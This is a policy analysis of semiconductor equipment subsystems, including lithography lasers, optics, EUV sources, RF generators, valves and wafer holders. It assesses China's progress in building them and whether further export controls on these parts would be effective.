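Announcements of success tend to make a subsystem look easier to produce than it is. In its 2019 annual report Hanbell, a leading supplier of pumps to the solar industry, said it had "successfully passed" validation at several large Chinese semiconductor companies. In May 2025 it told investors that chipmakers were using its pumps in small batches for some processes and still testing them for others. SKY cites this history to show how hard it is for newcomers to enter its market. SKY has an interest in making that case, but both statements are Hanbell's own. The 2019 announcement may well have been true for particular pumps and processes, but it didn't show that fabs would order them in quantity.

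Old figures, by contrast, make Chinese suppliers look weaker than they are. The prospectus that Hengyunchang filed in June 2025 gave the Chinese share of RF supplies as under 7%, but that was the figure for 2023, and the share had risen to almost 12% in 2024. The change was even larger for one type of finished tool. According to CSET, China's share of the world market for CMP tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Yole's 13.5% estimate for all subsystems is now two years old, so the true share in 2026 is probably higher.

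## Lithography subsystems: light sources, optics and stages

Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography, and they are trying to catch up partly by using foreign subsystems. A state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, reportedly with critical parts from Japan. A related machine that SMIC is testing reportedly has German lenses. China can't openly buy the main EUV subsystems, so a new control could probably do more to delay its immersion machines. The lasers for these machines look like the best target, provided Japan joins the control.

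### How a scanner works

The industry calls modern lithography tools scanners because they sweep a strip of light across the pattern they print. In an immersion DUV scanner, a laser fires pulses of 193 nm light, and optics called the illuminator shape the light into an even strip. The strip shines through the reticle, or photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. The projection lens shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer. The reticle and the wafer each sit on a stage, a fast and very precise moving platform. The two stages move in opposite directions so the whole pattern passes through the light. A layer of water about 1 mm thick fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus light at steeper angles than it could in air.

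A formula gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure:

**CD = k1 × λ / NA**

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the lens can collect light. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the photoresist and how light falls on the reticle. For a row of evenly spaced lines, k1 can't go below 0.25. The table applies that limit to four kinds of scanner. The DUV apertures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (2023), and the EUV aperture comes from *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026).

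| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Smallest line at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton fluoride (KrF), dry | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm |
| Argon fluoride (ArF), dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

Real machines don't quite reach the limit. EUV scanners of this type print lines down to 13 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32.

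At TSMC's 7 nm node the closest metal lines are 40 nm apart from centre to centre, so each line is about 20 nm wide. An immersion scanner can't print lines that fine in one exposure. The fab can instead print lines 160 nm apart and use deposition and etching to turn each one into four, a form of multi-patterning. The scanner then only has to print 80 nm features, for which k1 is a comfortable 0.56 (80 × 1.35 / 193). SemiAnalysis calculates that even a dry ArF scanner could make 7 nm chips this way, at a k1 of 0.385, though at a higher cost.

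The laser therefore determines the wavelength, and the lens and water determine the numerical aperture. But a scanner with good resolution can still be useless in production if its overlay or throughput is poor, and the formula covers neither. Overlay is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below, and it depends heavily on the stages and their sensors. The overlay of ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion machine from 2022, is about 1.5 nm. Throughput depends on the power of the light source and the speed of the stages. One of ASML's older immersion models processes 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

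### Excimer lasers

The laser in a DUV scanner is an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses by sending electrical discharges through a gas mixture that, for 193 nm light, contains argon and fluorine. The light must stay within a very narrow range of wavelengths, because the lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different distances, which blurs the image. The pulses must also have almost the same energy, or some lines will come out wider than others. The laser must meet these requirements at high power, day and night, while the discharges wear out its parts.

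Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent together have more than 80% of the market for ArF excimer lasers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). Such lasers have other uses, so the companies' share of lasers in scanners may differ. Cymer has belonged to ASML since 2013 but does its engineering in San Diego, and Gigaphoton is Japanese.

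US rules already restrict what Cymer can send to a Chinese toolmaker, but Japan's rules probably restrict Gigaphoton less. According to McGuire, whether they cover a Gigaphoton laser depends on which scanner the company designed it for, so Gigaphoton might be free to sell a laser designed for an older immersion or dry scanner.

The main Chinese contender is Beijing RSLaser, which shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018 with support from the "02 Special Project". Tom's Hardware reports that its 193 nm prototype fires 4,000 pulses a second and is meant for 90 nm and 65 nm tools, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner needs. Immersion lasers are therefore among the harder subsystems for China to make, though RSLaser may be further along than public information suggests.

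### Projection lenses

An immersion lens is a stack of large elements that together must form a nearly perfect image. Ordinary glass absorbs too much 193 nm light, so lens makers use very pure materials, including calcium fluoride crystal. They polish the surfaces until the roughness is less than a nanometre, as Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* explains. They also have to measure and correct errors this small, and mount the elements so that heat from the laser doesn't distort the image.

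Zeiss SMT has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983. Its revenue rose from €1.2 billion in 2016 to €4.1 billion in 2024, which gives a rough idea of the scale a rival would have to match. Nikon, the only other established maker of immersion scanners, makes its own lenses. It sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 fiscal year and none in the first three quarters of the next, so it probably has spare capacity to make lenses for a competitor, if it chose to sell them and the Japanese government allowed it.

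An immersion lens appears to pass the first test easily, since no foreign company openly sells one to Chinese toolmakers. But the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that the best-known Chinese immersion machine has Zeiss projection lenses, even though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both the report and Zeiss's statement are true, the lenses presumably came from used ASML machines or from spare parts. Stanciuc (2026) repeats the report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* but could not verify it independently.

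A new control on Zeiss's sales would do little about lenses salvaged from existing scanners. But a working immersion scanner is valuable to a Chinese fab, and using its lens to build another scanner adds no capacity, so toolmakers can gain only from scanners that are broken, idle or available abroad.

### Stages and position sensors

The wafer stage has to accelerate hard, then stop or reverse. It floats on air bearings or magnets to avoid friction. Laser interferometers or optical encoders measure its position to within a fraction of a nanometre, and control electronics correct its path within microseconds. In an immersion scanner, the stage also drags water along at up to a metre a second, and a single bubble in that water can spoil the pattern.

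ASML designs its stages together with the rest of the machine, so nobody sells an equivalent as a complete unit, but the parts are easier to buy. Zygo and Keysight in the United States and Heidenhain in Germany sell precise position-measuring systems, which other industries also use. Tom's Hardware points out that outside companies make many of the mechanical components in ASML's machines and can also sell them to other toolmakers, which is one way Chinese companies get parts. Beijing U-Precision, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University, has developed wafer stages.

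The sensors have many uses, so they often won't count as specially designed for a scanner, and of all the lithography parts they are the most likely to be missed by existing allied rules. It is less clear whether they are hard enough to replace. A Chinese toolmaker can buy or copy a good encoder and still get poor overlay, because overlay also depends on software, vibration, temperature and years of adjustment. Controlling sensors would make good overlay harder to achieve, but a lack of know-how is probably the larger obstacle.

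### EUV light sources and mirrors

EUV scanners need a different kind of light source. A powerful carbon dioxide laser, called the drive laser, hits 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin per second and turns them into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which emits light at 13.5 nm. The German company Trumpf makes the drive laser for ASML, and ASML's Cymer business developed the rest of the source. The source has to be powerful and keep tin from coating the nearest mirror.

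Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten of them (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). This is why source power matters so much, and why slightly worse mirrors greatly reduce throughput. Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML, and each takes months. According to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, EUV became viable for volume production in 2018, once reliable sources delivered more than 125 watts.

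Chinese sources are much less powerful than that. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up that came out of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, showed a prototype with just over 15 watts, about an eighth of the 2018 level, and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs three to five years to commercialise it. A second group, at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics and led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. A third approach makes the plasma with an electrical discharge, which TechPowerUp reported in 2025 needs no high-energy drive laser. If this approach ever becomes powerful enough, a control on Trumpf's lasers won't affect it.

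Chinese researchers also publish work on EUV optics. *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025), funded by two state science programmes, deals with machines more advanced than standard EUV scanners. But such optics are much easier to design on a computer than to polish.

### China's immersion scanners

China has a poor record in older lithography. SMEE built a prototype of its SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for 90 nm chips, in 2011. One Tom's Hardware article says the machine never achieved sustained commercial sales, while another from August 2026 says the series was in mass production by May 2025. Either way, it was still SMEE's most advanced shipping product 14 years after the prototype. In 2021 Khan wrote that SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine soon, with less than a third of the throughput of the leading machines. SMEE announced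 such a machine, the SSA/800, in 2023. Late that year a shareholder claimed that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, but the claim was later retracted.

The newer, more serious effort is an immersion scanner from Shanghai Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of Huawei-backed SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing it since September 2025. The scanner is designed for 28 nm chips but could be used at 7 nm or even 5 nm with multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* (2025). Stanciuc reports that Huawei pays for much of the work and pushes fabs to try the machines. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan described Huawei's role as project management, which the many separate Chinese suppliers had lacked.

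In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion scanners. Reuters then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, which was founded in 2023 with seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) of capital and had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

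"Mass production" is therefore an overstatement. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. If Aishengna's machines are as slow as Khan expected SMEE's to be, 20 of them would process fewer wafers than seven of ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said in July that yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers are what matter in a fab, and nobody outside the project has published those figures.

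For choosing controls, the parts matter more than the number of machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says that most of the parts are Chinese but some critical ones still come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. The reports don't name the Japanese parts. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese substitutes for excimer lasers and precision optics are weak, but this is a guess about what the machines contain.

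### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and was many times the size of ASML's machines. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines.

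Many of the parts were foreign. The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling EUV and DUV components, with a camera over each desk and a bonus for each success.

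The prototype's main weakness was its optics. The team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun made the machine operational by feeding the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The account warrants caution because it rests on anonymous sources. Beijing also has a record of overstating breakthroughs in chipmaking equipment, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank Center for New American Security (CNAS). CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says the same of earlier rumours, including one about 5 nm capability. But reporters uncovered this project while it was secret, so the usual motive for boasting is weaker. The reported details are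 also unflattering, since the machine is huge, uses borrowed parts and has produced no chips.

Little news has come out about the machine itself since then. In July 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production. In October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement supports reports that the project exists but gives no evidence of its progress.

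### Can China do it faster than ASML?

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It told Reuters that customers produced the first commercial chips in 2019, after nearly two decades and billions of euros of research. ASML delivered prototypes to TSMC and other customers in 2007–2008, and TrendForce dates TSMC's use of EUV in mass production to 2018, a year earlier than ASML does. If China also needed 18 years from its own prototype, it would produce commercial chips in 2043. If the Shenzhen machine is comparable to the ones ASML delivered in 2007–2008, China would produce them in about 2036 at the same pace.

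China can probably develop EUV faster than ASML did. ASML didn't know whether EUV would ever work commercially, and it had to find out which light source, mirrors and photoresist to use, while China can see which ones worked. As Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters, "they aren't starting from zero". The Shenzhen team also has ASML veterans who know what failed, foreign parts to copy, and a government that doesn't need a profit.

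But some of ASML's advantages are hard to copy. ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). The best of those suppliers worked with ASML willingly for decades, while China has to replace them or get their products secretly. ASML's customers also helped it fix machines in working fabs, a stage China can't start until its machine prints usable chips.

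Immersion scanners are a useful comparison because China has been trying to catch up in them for longer. Tom's Hardware estimates that ASML took about ten years, from 2010 to 2020, to get from mature 28 nm machines to ones that could support 5 nm production. Chinese companies are now testing their first 28 nm machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI Futures Project expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035. That forecast came out a month before the news about Aishengna, but five machines that still need testing are not a strong reason to change it much.

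In 2021 CSET predicted that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. That prediction has been right so far. The 2030 target that Reuters reported is for working chips from a prototype, so China could meet it and still be years from machines that a fab would buy.

### CSET's list, five years on

In 2021, CSET published a short list of lithography parts to control. Khan wanted the United States and Germany to restrict exports of light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers for EUV scanners. A companion CSET study by Hunt and colleagues added light sources for ArF immersion machines. Hunt and colleagues argued that China was already trying to make such parts, which is slow and expensive, and that imports would let it skip that work. The table gives an assessment of the list based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

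| Part | Leading suppliers | Chinese progress | What a new control would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV light sources | ASML's Cymer business (United States) | 15-watt prototype, against more than 125 watts for production | Little for complete sources, which China can't openly buy |
| Laser amplifiers for EUV | Trumpf (Germany) | Unclear, and some Chinese sources may not need them | Something, if Germany still allows sales of similar industrial lasers |
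| EUV mirrors and other optics | Zeiss (Germany) | The weakest part of the Shenzhen prototype | Little for new mirrors, more if it also caught used parts |
| Light sources for ArF immersion | Cymer (United States), Gigaphoton (Japan) | Prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm tools | The most, if Japan takes part |

The list was meant as a set of examples. It omits stages, their sensors and immersion lenses. Immersion lenses look more important now that Zeiss lenses have reportedly been found in a Chinese machine.

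Khan also suggested that Japan control tracks, the machines that coat the wafer with photoresist and develop it after exposure. A track is a separate tool, but it has to work in step with the scanner, and fabs buy the two together. Tokyo Electron had 89% of this market in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, so a control would need only Japan's cooperation. But it would probably do little to delay a 28 nm production line, because the Chinese maker Kingsemi has already reached 28 nm and is working on 14 nm.

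### Are the critical parts already out of reach?

The obvious objection to new lithography controls is that China already can't buy the parts that matter most. No customer in China has ever received an EUV scanner, and parts specially designed for one generally need an export licence. Zeiss says it supplies only ASML. The US government already restricts what American companies can sell to Chinese toolmakers. On this view, a new rule would mostly repeat existing ones and would annoy Germany and Japan for little gain.

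For EUV, the objection is largely right. The Shenzhen team got its foreign parts through salvage, second-hand purchases and disguised buyers, and the Nikon and Canon components were reportedly already under export restrictions. Another rule against selling such parts wouldn't have stopped the team. Checks on who buys used ASML machines might have, since an Alibaba site was still auctioning older ASML equipment in October 2025.

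It is weaker for immersion scanners. Aishengna reportedly depends on Japanese parts today, and a future round of controls could still reach them, according to an August 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, asked the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on every chipmaking subcomponent that China can't make itself, Reuters reported. Such controls would cover buyers that regulators haven't identified, which is useful because a company like Aishengna can operate for almost three years before outsiders hear of it.

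How much this would achieve depends on what the Japanese parts are. If they are lasers or sensors that Japan lets its companies sell, a control could delay the plan for 20 machines in 2027. If Japan already restricts them and they arrive through intermediaries, the problem is enforcement. Japanese officials are better placed than anyone outside China to find out which is true, since they can ask their own companies.

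AEI supports controls on vital components but gives priority to whole machines, because assembling a scanner from separate parts is much harder than buying one. That priority makes sense while Chinese fabs can still buy foreign immersion scanners, as most can. A fab with an ASML machine on order has little need for one from Aishengna, so delaying Aishengna would hardly affect it. Subsystem controls would matter much more if the allies stopped selling finished machines.

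Aishengna could also stockpile or smuggle enough lasers fairly easily, because it needs only about 25 for all the scanners it plans to build by the end of 2027. A maker of etching tools, by comparison, may use hundreds of RF generators in a year. Keeping the lasers running would be harder, because their discharge chambers and optics wear out and need regular replacement, though fabs could pass on spares ordered for the several hundred immersion scanners they already have.

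## Subsystems of etching, deposition and inspection tools

Chinese companies already build etching and deposition tools in volume, so a subsystem control could stop machines that fabs have already ordered as well as delay new models. Their share of the Chinese market for these tools passed 40% in 2025, according to van Gerven. Nearly all the subsystems have good suppliers outside the United States, so a US-only control would mostly fail the first test. The subsystems differ more on the second test, because Chinese firms undercut foreign rivals on some ordinary valves and power supplies but have trouble with the wafer holders, flow controllers and transfer valves that the most advanced processes need.

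### RF generators and matching networks

An RF generator supplies the high-frequency power that sustains the plasma. The plasma's electrical properties change whenever the gas, pressure or power changes, and when they are poorly matched to the generator, part of the power reflects back to it. A matching network between the generator and the plasma adjusts its capacitors until almost no power comes back. Many generators also shift their frequency slightly to reduce the reflected power, which is faster than adjusting a capacitor.

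Advanced etching makes matching harder because the tool switches the power between several levels thousands of times a second. According to Yole Group, the newest tools also apply specially shaped voltages to the wafer, instead of an ordinary RF signal, to control how hard the ions hit it. Advanced generators therefore differ from ordinary ones in their speed and control of the waveform. Frequency is a poor way to tell them apart, because ordinary industrial generators use some of the three frequencies (2, 13.56 and 27.12 MHz) that made up over 60% of the chip-equipment market in 2024, according to MarketPublishers' *Global RF Power Supply Market Growth 2026-2032*.

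The specifications that Hengyunchang publishes for its own generators show the difference:

| Product series | Intended use | Status, end of 2025 | Time to retune by frequency | Pulses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | Solar cells, displays, optical coatings | On sale | Not published | Not published |
| Bestda | 28 nm chips | Volume production | Under 100 ms | 10 to 10,000 |
| Aspen | 7–14 nm chips | Volume production | Under 10 ms | 10 to 20,000 |
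| Cedar | 5 nm chips and below | In validation | No delay at four preset settings | Not published, but can produce complex waveforms |

The leading suppliers are MKS and Advanced Energy of the United States, Trumpf Hüttinger of Germany and Daihen of Japan. Foreign companies, led by these four, had about 88% of China's chip-industry market in 2024. Comet of Switzerland also sells matching networks. Because two of the leading suppliers are American, a US control would stop more sales of this subsystem than of most others, but the German and Japanese companies could replace many of those sales.

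Hengyunchang supplies AMEC, Naura and Piotech in volume, and SMIC has accepted it as a supplier. Hengyunchang describes its products in volume production as equal to the foreign leaders' second-newest generation. That may be fair for deposition, since Piotech, which makes deposition tools, provided most of Hengyunchang's revenue in 2024. Hengyunchang has less of a record in etching. TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AMEC launched an etching tool that uses very-high-frequency RF power to etch holes 70 to 90 times as deep as they are wide. TrendForce doesn't say who makes the tool's RF generator. If the maker is foreign, a control could affect one of AMEC's most advanced products.

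### Pumps and valves

An etching chamber usually needs two pumps. A dry pump, often on the floor below the cleanroom, removes most of the air. A turbomolecular pump on the chamber then lowers the pressure further with blades that spin tens of thousands of times a minute. An advanced process needs steadier pressure and less vibration than an ordinary one, and its pumps must withstand harsher gases. Yole notes that fabs are also adding sensors to their pumps to keep the whole process under control.

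Edwards, a British company owned by Atlas Copco of Sweden, is the main supplier of vacuum pumps, and Ebara of Japan is a major rival in dry pumps. A US control alone would therefore stop few sales. SKY already sells thousands of dry pumps a year in China, mostly to fabs. Fabs often buy dry pumps themselves, so controlling these pumps would affect fabs more than toolmakers. Turbomolecular pumps are a better target because toolmakers fit them to their machines and China had few advanced ones in 2025. But in 2024 Yole Group expected Chinese price competition to spread to vacuum pumps soon.

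Valves differ more from one another. An isolation valve closes the pump off from the chamber and may move only occasionally. A transfer valve covers the slot through which a robot passes each wafer, so it opens and closes constantly, and a flake from its seal can land on the wafer and ruin a chip. In 2024 Chinese firms were beginning to undercut foreign ones on isolation valves, but transfer valves for the most advanced processes were hard to find in China. VAT of Switzerland is a leading supplier of valves that vibrate and shed particles as little as possible, so a control on advanced transfer valves would need Switzerland's support more than Japan's.

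Both pumps and valves have many other buyers. Solar-cell and display factories use them, as do laboratories and drug companies that freeze-dry their products.

### Gas delivery

A mass flow controller sets how much of each gas enters the chamber. In the common thermal type, gas passes through a heated tube, and a sensor measures the flow from the heat the gas carries away. A valve then corrects the flow. Advanced processes need controllers that respond quickly and give the same result every time. In atomic layer deposition, for example, the tool lets in short bursts of gas, and a wrong dose can leave a layer incomplete.

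Horiba and Fujikin of Japan and MKS and Brooks Instrument of the United States are among the leading suppliers of flow controllers. Few Chinese companies offered advanced controllers in 2024, and Hengyunchang was still reselling two Japanese brands in April 2026. It was also developing a sensor chip for its own controller, but on a total budget of only 3.5 million yuan (under $500,000), and had made only initial samples. Other Chinese companies specialise in flow controllers and are probably further ahead, so Hengyunchang's progress is weak evidence about the whole industry.

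The pipes, fittings and cabinets around the controllers are much easier to make. China has plenty of suppliers, as the falling prices at Fortune Precision suggest. American companies can also avoid a US control on such parts by making them elsewhere. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that equipment component makers such as UCT were already supplying China from plants outside the United States.

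Gaps in the Chinese supply chain can also close quickly. Until recently, China had no suppliers of ozone generators, which are useful for cleaning and some kinds of deposition, but it had several by 2024, according to Yole. Mass flow controllers have a wide market outside the chip industry, including solar and display factories, chemical plants and laboratories.

### Electrostatic wafer holders

An electrostatic wafer holder, or chuck, is a ceramic plate with electrodes inside. A high voltage on the electrodes pulls the wafer flat against the plate. Helium fills the tiny gap under the wafer and carries heat into the plate, which has heaters and cooling channels.

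Temperature control is the main difference between advanced and ordinary wafer holders. If one part of the wafer is slightly warmer than the rest, it etches at a different rate and the chips there may fail. Advanced holders therefore have many small heaters that the tool controls separately. The number of heaters is already one of the US control list's criteria for etching tools. Holders must also release the wafer cleanly and resist the plasma for months.

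Japanese companies such as Shinko Electric, NGK and TOTO are major suppliers of the holders, and Applied Materials and Lam design many of their own. The holders also need stable high-voltage power supplies, and Yole names XP Power of Singapore and Advanced Energy as the leading makers of these. Advanced holders from Chinese firms were hard to find in 2024, and Sprint Precision was still developing its own in 2026. The holders have few uses outside the chip industry, though some display and LED factories use simpler ones.

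### Wafer-handling robots

Most etching and deposition tools have at least two robots. One takes wafers out of their carrier in clean air, and the other moves them between chambers in a vacuum. The vacuum robot is harder to make because ordinary lubricants would evaporate and contaminate the wafers. Its arm has to place each wafer within a fraction of a millimetre, thousands of times a day, without shedding particles.

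Brooks Automation of the United States competes with Yaskawa and Rorze of Japan. Siasun, a Chinese robot maker, sells vacuum robots to Chinese toolmakers. In 2024 Yole expected both kinds of robot to be among the next products in which Chinese firms would compete on price. According to Hengyunchang's 2025 prospectus, however, China had no complex advanced versions. Both claims may be right, since a robot good enough for a 28 nm deposition tool is not necessarily fast or clean enough for a 5 nm one. Display factories, solar-cell lines and laboratories use similar robots, though mostly ones that work in air.

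### Parts of inspection tools

One important inspection tool is the critical-dimension scanning electron microscope (CD-SEM), which measures the width of lines on a chip. Its electron-beam column produces the beam, focuses it to a spot a few nanometres wide or less, and sweeps it across the wafer. A detector counts the electrons the surface gives off, and a computer turns the counts into an image. For advanced use, the column must keep the spot small at low energy, because a higher-energy beam can damage the chip. It must also give the same measurement of the same line day after day.

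According to TrendForce, Wellrun Microelectronics had one CD-SEM for volume production at 22 nm and another for research at 14 nm in September 2026. Several of its inspection and measurement tools were running on production lines for older chips. Only lithography tools had a lower domestic share in China than CD-SEMs. These reports come from Chinese media and partly from the company, and they don't show how many of the machines' parts are Chinese.

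Hitachi High-Tech of Japan and Applied Materials build columns for their own microscopes. Chinese toolmakers can't normally order these columns, so a control on complete columns would add little. They can buy parts such as electron emitters, detectors and high-voltage supplies, but similar parts go into the ordinary electron microscopes that universities and hospitals use around the world. Japan would have to join any control on CD-SEM parts. Hitachi leads in CD-SEMs, but McGuire overlooked it when telling Congress that the five largest toolmakers had the whole market for the most advanced measurement and inspection tools.

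Optical inspection tools find defects by shining bright light on the wafer and recording how it reflects or scatters. Shorter wavelengths reveal smaller defects, so advanced tools need an intense ultraviolet lamp or laser. They also need fast detectors that can sense very faint light. Hamamatsu of Japan makes such detectors, which are similar to those in medical scanners and laboratory instruments. It also owns Energetiq, an American maker of laser-driven lamps. Hengyunchang's prospectus says that China made some optical parts in 2025 but no advanced ones, which is limited evidence about any particular lamp or detector.

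Etching and deposition tools also contain instruments that monitor the process as it runs. Inficon of Switzerland and MKS are the main suppliers, according to Yole. Toolmakers are beginning to use a type of gas analyser that shows in real time whether each reaction in atomic layer deposition has finished. Controlling exports of these analysers could make a Chinese tool harder to develop and tune, though it might not stop the tool from working.

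### Why generators are easier to replace than wafer holders

Chinese firms are replacing imported RF generators fairly quickly, as their growing share of the Chinese market shows. They seem to be making much slower progress with advanced wafer holders, even though a wafer holder is mostly a ceramic plate and a generator is full of fast electronics.

One reason is that a generator maker can start with less demanding customers. Hengyunchang developed its four series over twelve years, the first for solar cells, displays and other industrial coatings, and the later ones for increasingly advanced chips. Sales of each series could help pay for the next. A company that wants to make advanced wafer holders has fewer customers to learn from, since making a solar cell doesn't require such precise temperature control.

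Engineers can also improve a generator faster than a wafer holder. They can connect the generator to a test load, measure how quickly it responds, change the software and try again the same day. To improve a wafer holder, they may have to change the ceramic, fire a new plate and wait weeks for the result. Some faults appear only after the holder has been used for thousands of wafers. Measuring a foreign holder doesn't reveal how its maker mixed and fired the ceramic.

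Generators are also more standardised than wafer holders. A toolmaker connects a generator to the machine with cables and a data link, so a supplier can adapt the same model for several customers. A wafer holder has to fit the shape, gas flow and electrical design of one chamber, so its supplier needs the toolmaker's cooperation from the beginning and may sell only a few hundred of each design.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Hengyunchang's sales stopped growing in 2025, and in April 2026 it had orders worth 157 million yuan, less than four months of sales at the 2025 rate. Its foreign rivals are also improving their products. Advanced Energy released its third generation of generators in 2008 and its fifth in 2023, so by the time a Chinese company matches today's best product, a better one may be on sale.

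Imports could grow even if Chinese suppliers keep gaining market share. Huajin Securities cites a forecast that China's market for RF power systems will double from 6.56 billion yuan in 2024 to 13.31 billion in 2029. Foreign suppliers' sales were about 5.8 billion yuan in 2024. If the forecast is right, Chinese suppliers would need about 57% of the market in 2029 to keep foreign sales from growing. A control could therefore still affect many generators several years from now.

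The evidence on wafer holders is also weaker. No Chinese market share is available for them, and Yole's assessment is two years old. A toolmaker may have developed a good holder for its own machines without announcing it.

### What toolmakers say about Chinese parts

AMEC and Naura don't appear to publish regular, audited figures for the share of Chinese parts in their tools. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, reportedly told investors in 2023 that Chinese suppliers would be able to replace all the restricted parts in AMEC's etching tools within about a year. But the replacements might not work as well, and AMEC might not use them in every machine. Foreign companies still dominated the Chinese market for RF power supplies in 2024. In April 2026 the Chinese broker CITIC Securities still considered the domestic share of key components relatively low, according to gmt8press' *CITIC Securities* (2026).

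In August 2026 Yin said that AMEC aimed to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). This figure refers to the kinds of tool AMEC sells, which would rise to over 100, not the parts inside them. If AMEC succeeds, it will need more kinds of subsystem than it does now, including some that no Chinese company yet makes well.

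Even an honest figure for domestic parts can mislead, for several reasons:

- **Counting parts:** a chipmaking tool has tens of thousands of parts. It could be 95% Chinese by number and still need a foreign generator, wafer holder and flow controller.
- **Counting sellers:** Hengyunchang sells Japanese and German pumps alongside its own products. A toolmaker that counts purchases from Chinese companies would count these pumps as Chinese.
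- **Parts within parts:** a Chinese generator may contain foreign components. Hengyunchang began to use Chinese capacitors in 2021, but was still testing fully Chinese versions of its products in 2026.

Toolmakers also have reasons to exaggerate how much they buy from domestic suppliers. A high share reassures investors that new controls won't stop production, and pleases a government that wants self-reliance. But a company that still depends on a foreign supplier may prefer to say nothing about replacing it.

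Suppliers' accounts are a useful check. Hengyunchang told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that it was Piotech's largest supplier of RF power systems in 2024, and one of its ten largest suppliers of parts. This is good evidence that Piotech has largely replaced imports of RF power systems, but not that AMEC or Naura has.

Naura led the work on China's first quality-management standard for chip equipment and components, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026). The industry had relied on general manufacturing standards. A common standard could save suppliers from meeting different requirements for each customer, but suppliers would still have to show that each part works in a fab.

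Large toolmakers can afford to help their suppliers. AMEC spent 908 million yuan on research in the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce reports, about 11 times what Hengyunchang spent in all of 2025. If a control threatened AMEC's production, the company could move some of that money and some of its engineers to developing the missing part.

### Parts that ordinary factories also buy

Ordinary factories buy many of the same subsystems as toolmakers, which makes a control harder to enforce. Suppliers sold more than 100,000 RF power supplies for chipmaking equipment worldwide in 2025, at an average price of $11,346, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Power Subsystems for Semiconductor Equipment Market Growth 2026-2032*. These are rough commercial estimates, and the publisher doesn't explain how it reached them. Even so, RF power supplies clearly sell in far larger numbers than EUV scanners,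 of which ASML ships a few dozen a year.

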